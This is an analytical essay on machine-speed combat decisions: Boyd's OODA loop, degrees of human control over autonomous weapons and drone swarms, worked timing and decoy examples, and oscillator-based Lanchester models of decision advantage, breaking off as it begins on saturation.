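# Machine-speed combat decisions, human limits and the opponent's decision cycle

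## Decision cycles, swarms and degrees of human control

A decision cycle is the repeated process by which a person or an armed force takes in what is happening, makes sense of it, chooses what to do and acts. The best-known model is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed in the 1970s. Boyd argued that a side that runs through the cycle faster or better than its opponent gains an advantage. Armies have long tried to shorten their own cycles, but software can now carry out several of the steps at machine speed, in milliseconds to seconds, faster than a person can assess each case. Cheap drones also arrive in numbers that leave a defender little time to deal with each one.

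The three main questions are whether speed can disrupt an opponent or only lets a force finish the same work sooner, where people become the limit on what a force can do, and what human control over the use of force can remain past that point.

Much of the public argument gets stuck on vocabulary. Even the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* pointed out in July 2026. Officials, campaigners and manufacturers use the same words for different things.

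### One engagement, step by step

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. For example, suppose a crew is guarding a fuel depot against a single attack drone. A radar detects a small moving object. The crew or its software identifies the object by comparing its speed, height and heading with those of friendly aircraft and by pointing a camera at it. The crew or software then assigns a gun, a jammer or an interceptor drone to the target, depending on range and remaining stock. A person or the software approves the shot, and the weapon fires. The sensors check whether the drone fell, and if it did not, the crew tries again. In Boyd's terms, detection is observation, identification is most of orientation, assignment and approval are the decision, and the assessment starts the next loop.

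Suppose, for illustration, that the drone flies at 50 metres a second, the radar detects it 5 kilometres away, and the crew must bring it down before it comes within 1 kilometre. The crew has 80 seconds. The radar takes 5 seconds to confirm the track, and a person takes 30 to identify the drone, 5 to assign a weapon and 10 to approve its use. The interceptor takes 20 seconds to arrive, and assessing the result takes another 5. That adds up to 75 seconds, so the crew has time for only one attempt. If software identifies, assigns and approves in one second, the first attempt ends at 31 seconds and a second at 56.

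But most of that gain comes from automating identification alone. If identification takes one second and everything else is unchanged, the first attempt ends at 46 seconds and a repeat shot under the same approval ends at 71. The crew keeps its human approver and still gets two shots. The drawback is that the approver now depends on the software to identify the object correctly. If six drones arrive together, however, a person who spends 45 seconds on each will deal with only one in time.

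A person can be involved at any step of this chain, and real systems automate different steps. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US national security outlet, contrasts two Ukrainian examples. The Avengers software identifies up to 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week in drone and camera footage, and people then validate the targets and allocate munitions. The Octopus interceptor drone detects and destroys incoming drones without a person approving each intercept.

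### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe where the person stands when a weapon uses force:

- **Human in the loop:** the system uses force only after a person authorises it.
- **Human on the loop:** the system uses force without authorisation while a person supervises and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system selects and attacks targets without a person authorising, supervising or intervening.

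The scheme has changed little since Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early campaign report against "killer robots", but two of its terms need tightening. "Authorises" has to mean authorising force against a particular target or group of targets that the person has picked out. Otherwise every weapon would count as in the loop, since somebody always launches it. "Can stop it" has to mean that the person can stop it in time. Human Rights Watch puts a weapon whose supervision is too limited to matter in the same class as one with no supervisor.

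American policy uses other words for roughly the same divisions. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further operator input. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, so a weapon the Pentagon calls "autonomous" may well have a person watching over it. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, matches semi-autonomous weapons with "in the loop", supervised ones with "on the loop" and full autonomy with "out of the loop".

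In everyday use, "in the loop" is a looser term that generally means only some degree of direct human involvement, as DiNapoli (2026) observes in *The End of the Loop*. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out that the phrases are not agreed legal categories. No American rule requires a human in the loop, according to Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite one.

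### Three hard cases

An officer picks out one ship on a radar picture and fires a missile at it. The missile flies to the area, switches on its seeker and homes in with no further instruction. This is human-in-the-loop control, because the officer authorised force against that ship and the missile's steering only carries out the choice. The Pentagon directive likewise classes such "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous, provided the crew follows procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on.

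By contrast, a missile sent into a stretch of sea to attack whatever warship it meets there selects its own target. The directive allows an operator to choose a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla, but a general type of ship or tank does not qualify. States negotiating over autonomous weapons in Geneva made much the same distinction. In September 2026 the chair of their expert group explained, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that a specific group means one the attackers have determined themselves. If people name only a category and the system finds the objects within it, the system still counts as autonomous.

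Even this distinction can become unclear as time passes. In a Just Security example, a brigade launches drones at a particular tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The American definition doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The stricter reading, under which they may not, seems right to the extent that the drones can no longer tell those tanks from others, because the commander's choice then no longer identifies any particular target.

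A mine fits the definition of a human-out-of-the-loop weapon. Whoever lays it does not authorise the particular explosion, and usually nobody is watching or able to call it off. It also needs no artificial intelligence, and as Anews notes, not every autonomous weapon does. According to the same article, people worry that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when, or where. The person who lays a mine does know where it will explode.

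One fair objection is that a pressure fuse reacts but does not select. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft from the same Geneva talks, reserves the label for weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target, and a pressure plate identifies nothing. A sea mine that detonates only for the magnetic and acoustic signature of a large ship is harder to exclude. The Pentagon avoids the problem by leaving mines out of its directive. The mine is still a useful case for questions of speed and control because it shows that a weapon can operate without a person even if the machine is not clever.

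When a drone loses its radio link after launch and completes the attack alone, whether a human is in the loop depends on whether a person had selected the target before the link failed. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a small drone that carries its own warhead, could keep pursuing a selected target after the connection dropped. A human is in the loop in that case, as with a homing missile. If no person had selected a target and the drone finds one for itself, the human is out of the loop. Under its 2012 directive, the U.S. Department of Defense required designers of semi-autonomous drones to make sure that a drone with a broken link would engage only targets an operator had already selected.

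A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 fell between those two descriptions. Russian operators sent a drone towards a petrol station, and onboard software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks selected the final aim point. The drone hit an apartment building on its approach and killed three people. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* relays findings by Ukrainian officers and forensic teams that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which gave off radio traffic, and that the recovered computers held code listing the classes of object to attack. On the Geneva chair's reading, the drone was an autonomous weapon because people chose only the place and the class of object, leaving the software to choose the specific object. A defender of the attack could answer that the petrol station was the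 target and the tank only an aim point, which has some force if the operators meant to destroy the whole station.

Losing the radio link can also change the degree of human control. A supervised drone has a human on the loop while its radio works, but if the radio fails and the drone can go on selecting targets, the human is out of the loop. The degree of control therefore depends more on the engagement than on the model of weapon. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to fly a whole mission under supervision, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target. The Geneva group instead based its characterisation on what a system can do. This is understandable because negotiators have to classify hardware, but it does not establish who made the decision in a given attack.

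### What makes a swarm

A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate among themselves and take commands as a group. Experts cited by The Cipher Brief set the minimum at three drones. Beyond that, the number of drones matters less than what happens when one is lost.

If each drone has its own pilot and one drone is lost, another pilot has to notice and redirect a drone. This approach takes many people. Even a small drone can need up to six to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article from March 2026. In a salvo on pre-programmed paths, the other drones fly on to their own coordinates and the lost drone's target survives. In a swarm, another drone takes over the target without a person telling it to. Nemyx, the swarming software of the American company Auterion, works this way.

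The boundary is gradual. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, in service for more than 20 years, can share out targets within a salvo so that the first missile attacks the highest priority and the second the next. Russia's V2U attack drones do something similar by sight, using wing colours to mark each drone's place in the order. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move ahead of its turn and take its followers with it. Both systems coordinate little beyond keeping their weapons from all attacking the same target.

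The size of a drone attack doesn't show whether the drones are working as a swarm. In March 2026 Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, but the Economist article reported only that swarms may have played a part. At the time, some Ukrainian analysts thought mature swarms of even tens of drones were two or three years off, mainly because the radio networks that let drones share data are hard to scale up. Defence planners also distinguish large attacks from swarms. A think-tank study covered by Breaking Defense forecasts that China will use both large mixed salvos of drones and missiles and autonomous swarms.

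Swarming also does not determine who authorises the attack. In the Ukrainian system Pasika, drones fly themselves to an area and circle there, communicating with one another by radio, until an operator orders them to strike targets that the operator has identified. The swarm therefore has a human in the loop. A single mine operates with the human out of the loop, although it involves no coordination.

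### Levels of decision and their timescales

Military writers sort decisions into three levels. Tactical decisions, such as whether to shoot at a drone or where to move a platoon, concern a single fight and take seconds to minutes. Operational decisions, such as which bridges to destroy this week or where to send the reserve, arrange fights into a campaign. Strategic decisions set the aims and limits of a war, including whether to fight it. Operational and strategic decisions take from hours to months.

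The times below are rough orders of magnitude, and they vary a good deal with training, equipment and the difficulty of the case.

| Task | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Human choice reaction: pressing the right one of several buttons at an expected signal | 0.3 to 1 second |
| Considered identification: checking one unfamiliar object against other information | 10 seconds to several minutes |
| Staff plan: a headquarters turning a mission into orders | Hours to days |
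| Automated engagement: from a confirmed track to the command to fire | Milliseconds to a few seconds |

A person who already knows what an object is can press a button within about a second, which is fast enough for many engagements. Identifying the object takes far longer. When people are too slow for a fight, the cause is usually the time needed for identification or the number of objects waiting, and less often their reflexes.

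Claims about machine speed often shift between rows of this table. The Cipher Brief's article on Ukraine says that cheap drones and automated identification have cut the time from spotting a target to striking it from days to minutes, and a few paragraphs away it says that a supervised interceptor can fire within fractions of a second. Only the interceptor's speed rules out a person approving each shot. When an attack takes minutes, a person has time to approve it, provided there are not too many attacks at once.

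The same slide can occur in official doctrine. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new guidance on targeting, the process US forces use to decide what to fire at. According to the Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the guidance envisions AI initiating actions while people monitor, and warns that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The warning is easy to understand for a ship under missile attack, but much less so for a headquarters choosing tomorrow's targets, where a person would have hours to check the targets one by one unless the headquarters decided to strike far more of them.

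## What it means to get inside an opponent's decision cycle

Boyd's theory grew out of a wrong prediction about aircraft. In 1974 two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17, competed for a US Air Force contract. Boyd had worked out a way to compare fighters by how quickly each could gain or lose energy, and his charts pointed to a close contest, but the YF-16 won by a wide margin. Boyd concluded that his charts left out how fast an aircraft could switch from one manoeuvre to another, a change he called a fast transient. A pilot who can brake and turn abruptly makes a pursuer overshoot, and the pursuer becomes the target. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), an edition of Boyd's lectures with a primer by Frans Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore, tells this story.

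Boyd thought he saw the same pattern elsewhere. *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), a set of slides on the theory, groups the fly-off with the American F-86's success against the MiG-15 in Korea, the German defeat of France in 1940 and Israel's 1976 raid to free hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda. After retiring in 1975, he built such cases into "Patterns of Conflict", a briefing of nearly 200 slides covering warfare from Sun Tzu to modern guerrilla war. He briefed audiences more than 1,500 times but formally published nothing, so the slides and some poor-quality tape recordings are the main record of what he thought.

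In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, the posthumous edition of his slides, Boyd (2018) advises a force to work at a faster tempo than its adversary "or, better yet, get inside" the adversary's loop. Tempo is the rate at which a force completes useful decision cycles relative to its opponent. The phrase "better yet" suggests that getting inside the loop involves more than a faster tempo. It should make events ambiguous to the opponent and leave it unable to form a mental picture that matches them.

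A force is inside its opponent's decision cycle when it changes the situation again before the opponent's response to the last change takes effect. Suppose a commander needs three hours to learn of a breakthrough and move a reserve to meet it. If the attackers turn towards a different town every two hours, the reserve keeps arriving where they used to be. After a few rounds, the commander's reports also contradict each other, some units are following old orders while others follow new ones, and each further order adds to the confusion.

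### The full diagram

Boyd's drawing of the OODA loop is more complicated than the four-step circle most people know. It appears in "The Essence of Winning and Losing", a very short briefing that he finished in 1995, two years before his death. A printing error cut off part of the drawing in the 2018 edition, and Air University's *Errata* restored it.

Observation takes in outside information, changing circumstances and the results of the force's own actions. It feeds orientation, where the force interprets new information through cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience and what Boyd called analysis and synthesis, which is taking ideas apart and recombining the pieces. Orientation feeds decision, which Boyd labelled a hypothesis, and decision feeds action, which he labelled a test. Decision and action also feed back into observation, so a force keeps observing while it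 decides and acts.

Boyd also drew two arrows out of orientation and labeled both "implicit guidance and control". One goes straight to action, skipping decision. A gunner who has seen the same silhouette a hundred times fires without deliberating, and a unit whose members have trained together for years can act in much the same way. The other arrow goes back to observation because expectations determine where people look, so a crew that expects drones from the north points its camera north.

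The shortcut to action relies on a stock of ready responses, which, according to an article in Small Wars Journal, is efficient but makes a force predictable. An automated air defence depends on the shortcut almost entirely. Its orientation consists of a target library, training data and firing thresholds that engineers chose before the attack, so an opponent who works out those choices can foresee what the system will do.

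Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the point of main effort, because it shapes how a force observes, decides and acts. Errors in orientation also tend to last. A faulty radar reading is usually replaced by a correct one within seconds, but a mistaken belief about the enemy's plan can survive much contrary evidence because it affects which reports a staff asks for and which it dismisses. Osinga concludes from this that a force needs several ways of interpreting events, and people of different backgrounds to supply them. It also needs a common doctrine, or its units will surprise one another. These two needs are in tension, and there is no formula for balancing them.

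### Four ways to disrupt a cycle

On an early slide of "Patterns of Conflict", Boyd recommended clouding or distorting an adversary's observations, orientation and decisions, and impeding the adversary's actions. Each step of the loop can therefore be attacked in its own way, and there are clear examples from the wars of the twentieth century.

An attacker can keep an opponent from observing by destroying or jamming its sensors. At the start of the 1991 air war against Iraq, American helicopters destroyed two early-warning radar sites near the Saudi border, and strike aircraft flew through the gap. The Iraqis could tell they had lost the radars but could not see what was coming through.

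Deception can disrupt an opponent's orientation, the way it interprets what it observes, while its sensors keep working. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies used double agents, false radio traffic and a fictitious army group to persuade the German command that the main invasion would come near Calais. The Germans saw the Normandy landings but took them for a diversion, and kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. Better reconnaissance of the beaches would have helped them little, because the staff interpreted each new report to fit the same mistaken belief.

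An attacker can delay an opponent's decision by cutting communication between those who have the information and those who decide, or by giving a headquarters more problems than it can settle. On 13 May 1940, German infantry crossed the river Meuse at Sedan, supported by heavy bombing that cut French telephone lines and spread panic. French commanders had tanks and infantry for a counterattack, but they spent the night seeking and confirming orders. The counterattack began the next morning, when German tanks were crossing too.

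Preventing an opponent from acting works even when they have understood the situation and decided promptly. In 1944, Allied aircraft wrecked bridges and railways across France, and resistance fighters added sabotage and ambushes. The SS armoured division Das Reich was ordered from the south of France to Normandy and took about two weeks to make a journey that should have taken a few days.

These attacks differ in whether the victim knows that something is wrong. A radar crew with a blank screen knows, as does a general whose tanks cannot cross a river, so both can look for a remedy. A staff that believes a false story sees no need for one, and working more efficiently only makes it more helpful to its opponent.

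Disruption also comes in degrees. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* (Price, 2023) examines a list of conditions of collapse that Boyd wrote in 1987. Boyd was content to split an enemy force into isolated remnants that stopped cooperating, and to deal with those later.

### Speed or a wrong picture

INFORMS (2010), the American association for operations research, summarises the simpler, popular version of the theory as "the shorter OODA loop always wins" and calls it an over-simplification. This version reached official policy in the 1990s, when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff promised in *Joint Vision 2010* that American forces would observe, orient, decide and act much more quickly than their opponents. The claim that machine speed must push people out of the loop relies on the same reading.

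Osinga acknowledges in Brown and Osinga that Boyd told forces to go faster, but shows that speed was only part of his advice. In tactics, Boyd wanted a force to go through its decision loop more inconspicuously, more quickly and more irregularly than its opponent. A force that attacks every 40 minutes may be fast, but its opponent can learn the pattern and predict the next attack. Osinga therefore treats speed as something to vary.

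Speed matters less at higher levels. In what Boyd called grand tactics, roughly the operational level, he wanted to create repeated mismatches between the events an adversary observes or imagines and those the adversary must react to in order to survive. In strategy, he wanted to break the trust and connections that hold an opposing organisation together. That takes longer, and a faster headquarters may contribute little.

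Boyd's fuller claim is that a force wins by giving its opponent a wrong picture of events while keeping its own accurate enough to act on. Acting fast is one way to do this, as when an opposing commander's reserve always arrives late. Deception is another, and it can require patience. The Allies spent months building the fictitious army that held German divisions at Calais.

The two readings often lead to the same advice. If two headquarters have equally good information and one needs an hour where the other needs two, the quicker one has the advantage on both readings. The readings differ when the quicker side believes something false, because only the fuller reading implies that it should stop and check.

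Boyd ended his air-combat briefing with the line "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives". Handling change is harder than producing it, and a force can produce more than its own units can follow. In a later briefing, "Organic Design for Command and Control", Boyd warned that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to confusion and finally to chaos. By harmony he meant that units share enough understanding to cooperate without constant instructions. If units lack that understanding, a headquarters that doubles the rate of its orders may leave them unable to keep up, which is the effect it intended for the opponent.

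### Objections and replies

The British officer J. P. Storr denies that real headquarters have OODA loops. By his figures, a division takes at least 12 hours to plan an operation and about 24 to carry it out, so its cycle should last 36 hours. But divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted much faster than that, because they kept observing while they acted and people at several levels made decisions at the same time.

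Osinga replies that Boyd knew this. In "Patterns of Conflict" every unit has its own cycle, short for a platoon and long for a division, and the faster cycles must fit within the slower ones to keep the whole force coherent. In the 1995 diagram, observation is also continuous. But Storr's criticism is fair when applied to the simple loop. Richards, in *Science, Strategy and War*, a review of Osinga's earlier book of the same name, recalls that Boyd himself often briefed that loop before he saw that it could not work, because nobody stops observing in order to decide.

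The reply also makes the advice to be quicker than the opponent's cycle hard to test, because if a division contains hundreds of overlapping loops, nobody can say how long the division's cycle lasts. The aviation historian Michael Hankins complains that the concept is so vague that admirers and critics can each see in it what they want.

Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist, made an objection that matters more for automated weapons. Small Wars Journal reports that he called Boyd's diagram a stage model with multiple loops, but he objected that it left out delay. An order takes time to produce any effect, the effect takes time to build up, and news of the effect takes time to come back. Brehmer's "dynamic OODA loop", published in 2005, borrows these delays from control engineering.

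At the fuel depot, each attempt takes 31 seconds even with identification, assignment and approval automated. Confirming the radar track, flying the interceptor out and checking the result take 30 of those seconds, so a computer a thousand times faster would save less than one second per attempt.

Delay can also make acting quickly harmful. Someone who turns up a slow shower every two seconds gets scalded, because the water they feel reflects the setting from several turns ago. A commander who sends a second company before hearing how the first one did makes the same error, and so does software that fires a second interceptor while the first is still on its way to the target. Boyd's final diagram arguably allows for Brehmer's point, because it feeds the results of action back into observation, but it doesn't show how long each step takes. A reader who uses it to judge where time goes will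 probably spend too much effort on the decision step.

Historians question Boyd's evidence. Osinga, who admires him, concedes that he cherry-picked history, relied on secondary sources and never tested the loop as a hypothesis. Lecturing to Marine officers in 1989, Boyd promised to begin with a confusing mass of data rather than the answer. Yet his slides present variety, rapidity, harmony and initiative as the key qualities before the historical survey begins, and the survey then confirms them. His sources on the German campaigns include Field Marshal Erich von Manstein's memoirs and B. H. Liddell Hart's interviews with captured German generals, who had reputations to protect.

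Boyd did record failures, listing five unsuccessful blitzkrieg campaigns on one slide alongside 12 successful ones, from Poland in 1939 to the Middle East in 1973. But a list of outcomes cannot separate the effect of tempo from everything else that decides a campaign. On another slide, Boyd noted that the Germans had more forces than the Poles in 1939, which partly explains that victory without any theory of decision cycles. The effect of tempo is also hard to isolate in the air war over Korea, where Osinga credits American success to good training and a cockpit with a better view as well as to fast transients. The 1974 fly-off showed that an agile aircraft beats a less agile one, but it did not show that a confused army collapses.

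James Hasik, another critic, objects that Boyd argues by analogy when he draws on quantum mechanics and thermodynamics. Osinga answers that eminent scientists and economists borrowed from other fields in the same way. That precedent excuses the borrowing, but it doesn't make Boyd's analogies evidence for his theory.

The history therefore only weakly supports the idea that a high tempo reliably makes opponents collapse. The narrower point about orientation is stronger because it hardly depends on Boyd's history. A force that acts on a false picture of the situation will misdirect its effort, and acting sooner gives it less time to discover the error.

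### A fast defender and a slow deceiver

*Speed versus Quickness*, an essay on a website about Boyd's ideas, describes a hypothetical case in which adversary A understands how adversary B interprets events and uses that knowledge to plan a deception. The essay warns against generalising from such an extreme case. Adding numbers to the example can show where speed helps each side.

Suppose the fuel depot has ten interceptors, and software launches one at every object that looks like an attack drone, one second after the radar confirms the track. The attacker's staff has spent a week studying the defence and has built ten cheap decoys that match an attack drone's speed, height and radar reflection. The decoys arrive together and the software launches all ten interceptors. Five minutes later four armed drones arrive and meet no resistance, even though the defender made ten decisions in a few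 seconds and the attacker took a week to make one.

A faster computer would not have saved the depot. If the software had reacted in a tenth of a second, it would have used up its interceptors slightly sooner. A fast reaction helps the attacker's deception here, because the defender commits itself when it has only the information the attacker has arranged.

Suppose a camera can tell a decoy from an armed drone at 3 kilometres. At the speed and distances of the earlier example, an incoming object comes within that range 40 seconds after detection, and the defender has 80 seconds in all. The interceptor's flight takes up the last 20 seconds, so the defender must launch by the 60-second mark, which leaves 20 seconds to identify the object. A person who needs 30 seconds per object cannot identify even one. Software that needs one second per object can check all ten decoys and save the interceptors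 for the armed drones.

In this version, speed helps the defender, who is the target of the deception, because it allows a later decision based on better information. But a defender who waits for the camera has no time for a second attempt if the first interceptor misses. The attacker could also launch thirty decoys at once, which would leave ten unchecked at the deadline if the camera handles them one at a time, or use decoys with dummy warheads, which might make the camera useless.

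Whether a defender should react early also depends largely on whether it can undo a mistake. Early reaction is usually sensible with an interceptor that can turn round, land and fly again after being launched at a decoy, or with a jammer that the crew can switch off. But a defender with ten missiles and no resupply until morning may lose the depot it is protecting if it reacts early, because it can't recover missiles fired at decoys.

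An attacker can also learn from a predictable defence. Each time the software reacts to a decoy, it reveals a little about which features trigger a launch, and the attacker can try a different shape or speed on the next raid. In that time, the software may complete thousands of firing loops without its orientation changing. If engineers study the recordings and update the target library overnight, the defender learns as well. The contest then depends on which side corrects its picture sooner between raids, over hours or days, and people do much of that work.

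The deceiver can act more slowly than the defender's computer, but the four armed drones must arrive before the crew reloads or someone recognises the trick. If reloading takes half an hour, the armed drones can arrive five minutes after the decoys, but a gap of an hour would waste the decoys.

Israel used a similar method against Syrian air defences in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley on 9 June 1982, but it deceived people rather than software. Israeli forces sent in drones that looked like attacking aircraft on radar. Syrian missile crews switched on their radars and fired, which revealed their positions and used up missiles that were ready to launch. Israeli missiles and aircraft then destroyed most of the batteries within hours.

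## Two models of disruption: being ahead and overloading

A defender can lose a contest of decision cycles because its responses always come late, or because it faces more decisions than it has time to make. Researchers have built mathematical models of both problems that are small enough to check by hand. The models lead to quite different conclusions about how much a faster decision helps.

### Decision-makers as oscillators

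Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a set of battle equations in 1916. In the version for aimed fire, each side loses units at a rate equal to the number of enemy units multiplied by the effectiveness of each. A force's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number, so a force with twice as many units as its opponent can fight it to a draw with units a quarter as effective. The equations have no separate term for command. Its effect is included in the effectiveness figure, which stays fixed for the whole battle.

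In *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling*, Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues (2023) let that figure change with the state of each side's decisions. They borrowed a 1986 model by the physicists Hidetsugu Sakaguchi and Yoshiki Kuramoto, which describes synchronisation among oscillators that affect one another's timing.

Each decision-maker, or agent, resembles the hand of a clock that goes round the OODA loop. The position of the hand is the agent's phase, and the natural frequency is the speed at which the hand would turn if the agent worked alone. Coupling is how strongly an agent adjusts its speed to the position of another agent's hand. Agents on the same side try to stay in step. Against the enemy, each agent tries to hold a chosen lead, which the paper calls frustration. For one agent facing one opponent, the equation is:

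speed = natural frequency − coupling × sin(own phase − opponent's phase − desired lead)

An agent speeds up when its lead is smaller than it wants and slows down when its lead is larger. The coupling and desired lead in Blue's equation belong to Blue. One sentence in the paper assigns them to Red, but it conflicts with the equation and the paper's table of symbols.

The order parameter, O, measures how well the agents on one side keep in step. If each phase is an arrow of length one on the clock face, O is the length of the average arrow. It is 1 when all the arrows point the same way, about 0.71 for two agents a quarter of a cycle apart, and 0 when the arrows cancel out. The phase lead, D, is the difference between the two sides' average phases. Ahern and colleagues multiply each side's physical effectiveness in Lanchester's equations by this factor:

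O × (1 + sin D) / 2

The opponent's lead is −D. Two coherent forces that are level each fight at half their physical effectiveness. If one is a quarter of a cycle ahead, it fights at full effectiveness and its opponent has no effect.

### What the simulations found

In the first of three test cases, Blue was a strict hierarchy of 21 agents, a caricature of a regular army, and Red was a randomly connected network of 21, a caricature of an insurgent group. The two sides had equal weapons, but Red's agents were about 10% faster on average. The researchers varied the lead each side sought and found that Red won over a wider range of settings than Blue did. They attributed this to Red's denser network.

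When both sides sought a lead of a quarter of a cycle, they kept overtaking each other and neither could hold it. Red won because it got ahead first and did enough damage early. When Blue sought a lead of an eighth of a cycle and Red a twelfth, Blue won. The paper's formula for two well-synchronised forces gives Blue a lead of only about 2 degrees out of 360 in that run. Between otherwise equal forces, a tiny lead can decide who wins, so a map of winners and losers exaggerates the power of decision advantage.

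The researchers then let casualties affect decisions. If casualties made a force worse at tracking its enemy, Red's advantage grew, and for some of Red's settings Blue lost whatever it did. If casualties made a force concentrate harder on its enemy, many contests ended in stalemate. In one of those runs, Red followed Blue so closely that its own agents stopped acting in sync with each other, and its effectiveness collapsed.

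The second case pitted two identical forces against each other, each with most of its strength in reserve, far from the fighting. Moderate internal coupling helped a side bring its reserves forward. With too much coupling, its agents matched one another's timing at the expense of their timing against the enemy. In one set of runs where Red had no internal coupling, Blue did best at a coupling of about 0.6 and began to lose above 1.

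In the third case, a connected Blue force of 50 groups faced five isolated Red concentrations. Total strength was equal, but Red had 2,750 units at each point of contact against Blue's 500. Blue could still win, even with slightly less lethal weapons, if it coordinated well enough to bring up reserves. Moving the reserves faster brought no sharp improvement, and a side with a large enough advantage in weapons eventually won regardless. The researchers also set Red to seek no lead, so they partly assumed the advantage that the case demonstrates.

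*Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators* (Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, included a third group in its model, a civilian population that did not try to get ahead of anyone. When Blue tried to stay too far ahead of Red, the population ended up ahead of Blue. A force that concentrates on outpacing insurgents might likewise leave the initiative to the civilians it is supposed to be working with.

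These results fit Boyd's warning about speed without harmony, but they aren't independent evidence for it, because the researchers built coherence into the effectiveness factor and chose the networks and most of the numbers themselves.

### The smallest possible contest

The paper does not work through a contest with one decision-maker on each side, but its equations are easy to solve in that case. Suppose Blue and Red have the same coupling, z, and neither aims at any particular lead. A single agent is always in step with itself, so O is 1. If Blue's natural frequency exceeds Red's by w, subtracting Red's equation from Blue's gives:

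dD/dt = w − 2z sin D

The left-hand side is the rate at which Blue's lead changes. The speed difference increases the lead and the coupling reduces it, until the lead settles where sin D = w/2z.

When w equals z, sin D is 0.5 and Blue leads by 30 degrees, a twelfth of a cycle. Blue's effectiveness factor is 0.75 and Red's is 0.25. If each side starts with 100 units and equal weapons, Blue destroys Red and has about 82 units left. To fight to a draw, Red would need about 1.73 times Blue's numbers, which is the square root of the threefold gap in effectiveness.

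Suppose Blue working alone would complete a cycle in 50 minutes and Red in 60. Once the lead has settled, both take about 54.5 minutes, because the coupling slows Blue down and speeds Red up. Blue is then about four and a half minutes ahead. Since both sides have the same tempo, Blue's entire advantage comes from timing.

That is a large advantage for four and a half minutes, but it depends on an assumed formula for effectiveness. *Mathematical Modelling of Decision Cycles in a Competitive Environment with Neutral Parties* (McLennan-Smith, Kalloniatis and colleagues, 2022) uses a milder formula, (2 + sin D)/2, under which a side that has fallen behind keeps at least half its normal effectiveness. With the same 30-degree lead, this gives 1.25 against 0.75 in Lanchester's equations, and Red could offset the difference with only 1.29 times the numbers. McLennan-Smith and colleagues acknowledge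 that validating any of these models is challenging, and until somebody does, neither 1.73 nor 1.29 is an estimate of a lead's value in battle.

An agent can also get ahead without being faster. If the two agents are equally fast but only Blue aims for a lead, Blue gets half the lead it aims for. McLennan-Smith and colleagues likewise found that a slower Blue could survive against a Red that sought no lead, although they also gave Blue a slightly higher rate of reinforcement.

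### When the faster side laps the slower

A sine cannot be greater than 1, so the lead can settle only while w is no more than 2z. Above that, the phases no longer lock. Blue pulls away, laps Red and comes up behind it again. The last three rows of the table are averages over a full lap.

| Blue's speed advantage (w) | Blue's effectiveness | Red's effectiveness | Numbers Red needs for a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
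| 0.5z | 0.63 | 0.38 | 1.29 times Blue's |
| z | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.73 times |
| 1.5z | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.65 times |
| 2z | 1.00 | 0.00 | No number is enough |
| 2.5z | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.73 times |
| 4z | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1.32 times |
| 10z | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.11 times |

The averages predict the result only if the battle lasts for many laps. In a short battle, the side that gets ahead first may win before the lead reverses.

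Taken literally, the table implies that a commander should be faster than the opponent but not much faster, since a side with a speed advantage of 10z does worse than one with 0.5z. This happens because the model works like a clock face, where a hand three-quarters of a turn ahead is in the same place as one a quarter of a turn behind. The model therefore treats a Blue force that is far ahead as if it were trailing.

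In war, being a full cycle ahead is different from being level. Suppose attackers turn towards a different town every two hours, while the defender's reserve needs three hours to respond. After six hours both sides complete a cycle at the same moment, so they appear level. But this does not help the defender, because the reserve has just reached the second town as the attackers turn away from the third.

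Ahern and colleagues chose the sine so that the advantage would repeat around the circle, and mention a function that levels off as the alternative. If the model used that function and counted whole laps in the lead, Blue's advantage would not fall and Blue would dominate. The fall is therefore almost certainly a result of how the model is built.

Something similar can happen in a real battle for a different reason. A commander who ignores every report and keeps the reserve at a central crossroads cannot be lured to the wrong town, however quickly the attackers change direction. Weak coupling loosely represents such a commander. But the modelled opponent recovers because the clock hands pass each other, and the equations don't include the location of its tanks.

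### Too many drones for the people deciding

Saturation occurs when threats arrive faster than a defender can decide on them or shoot at them. The defender may lose even if it understands the situation perfectly and makes every decision correctly.

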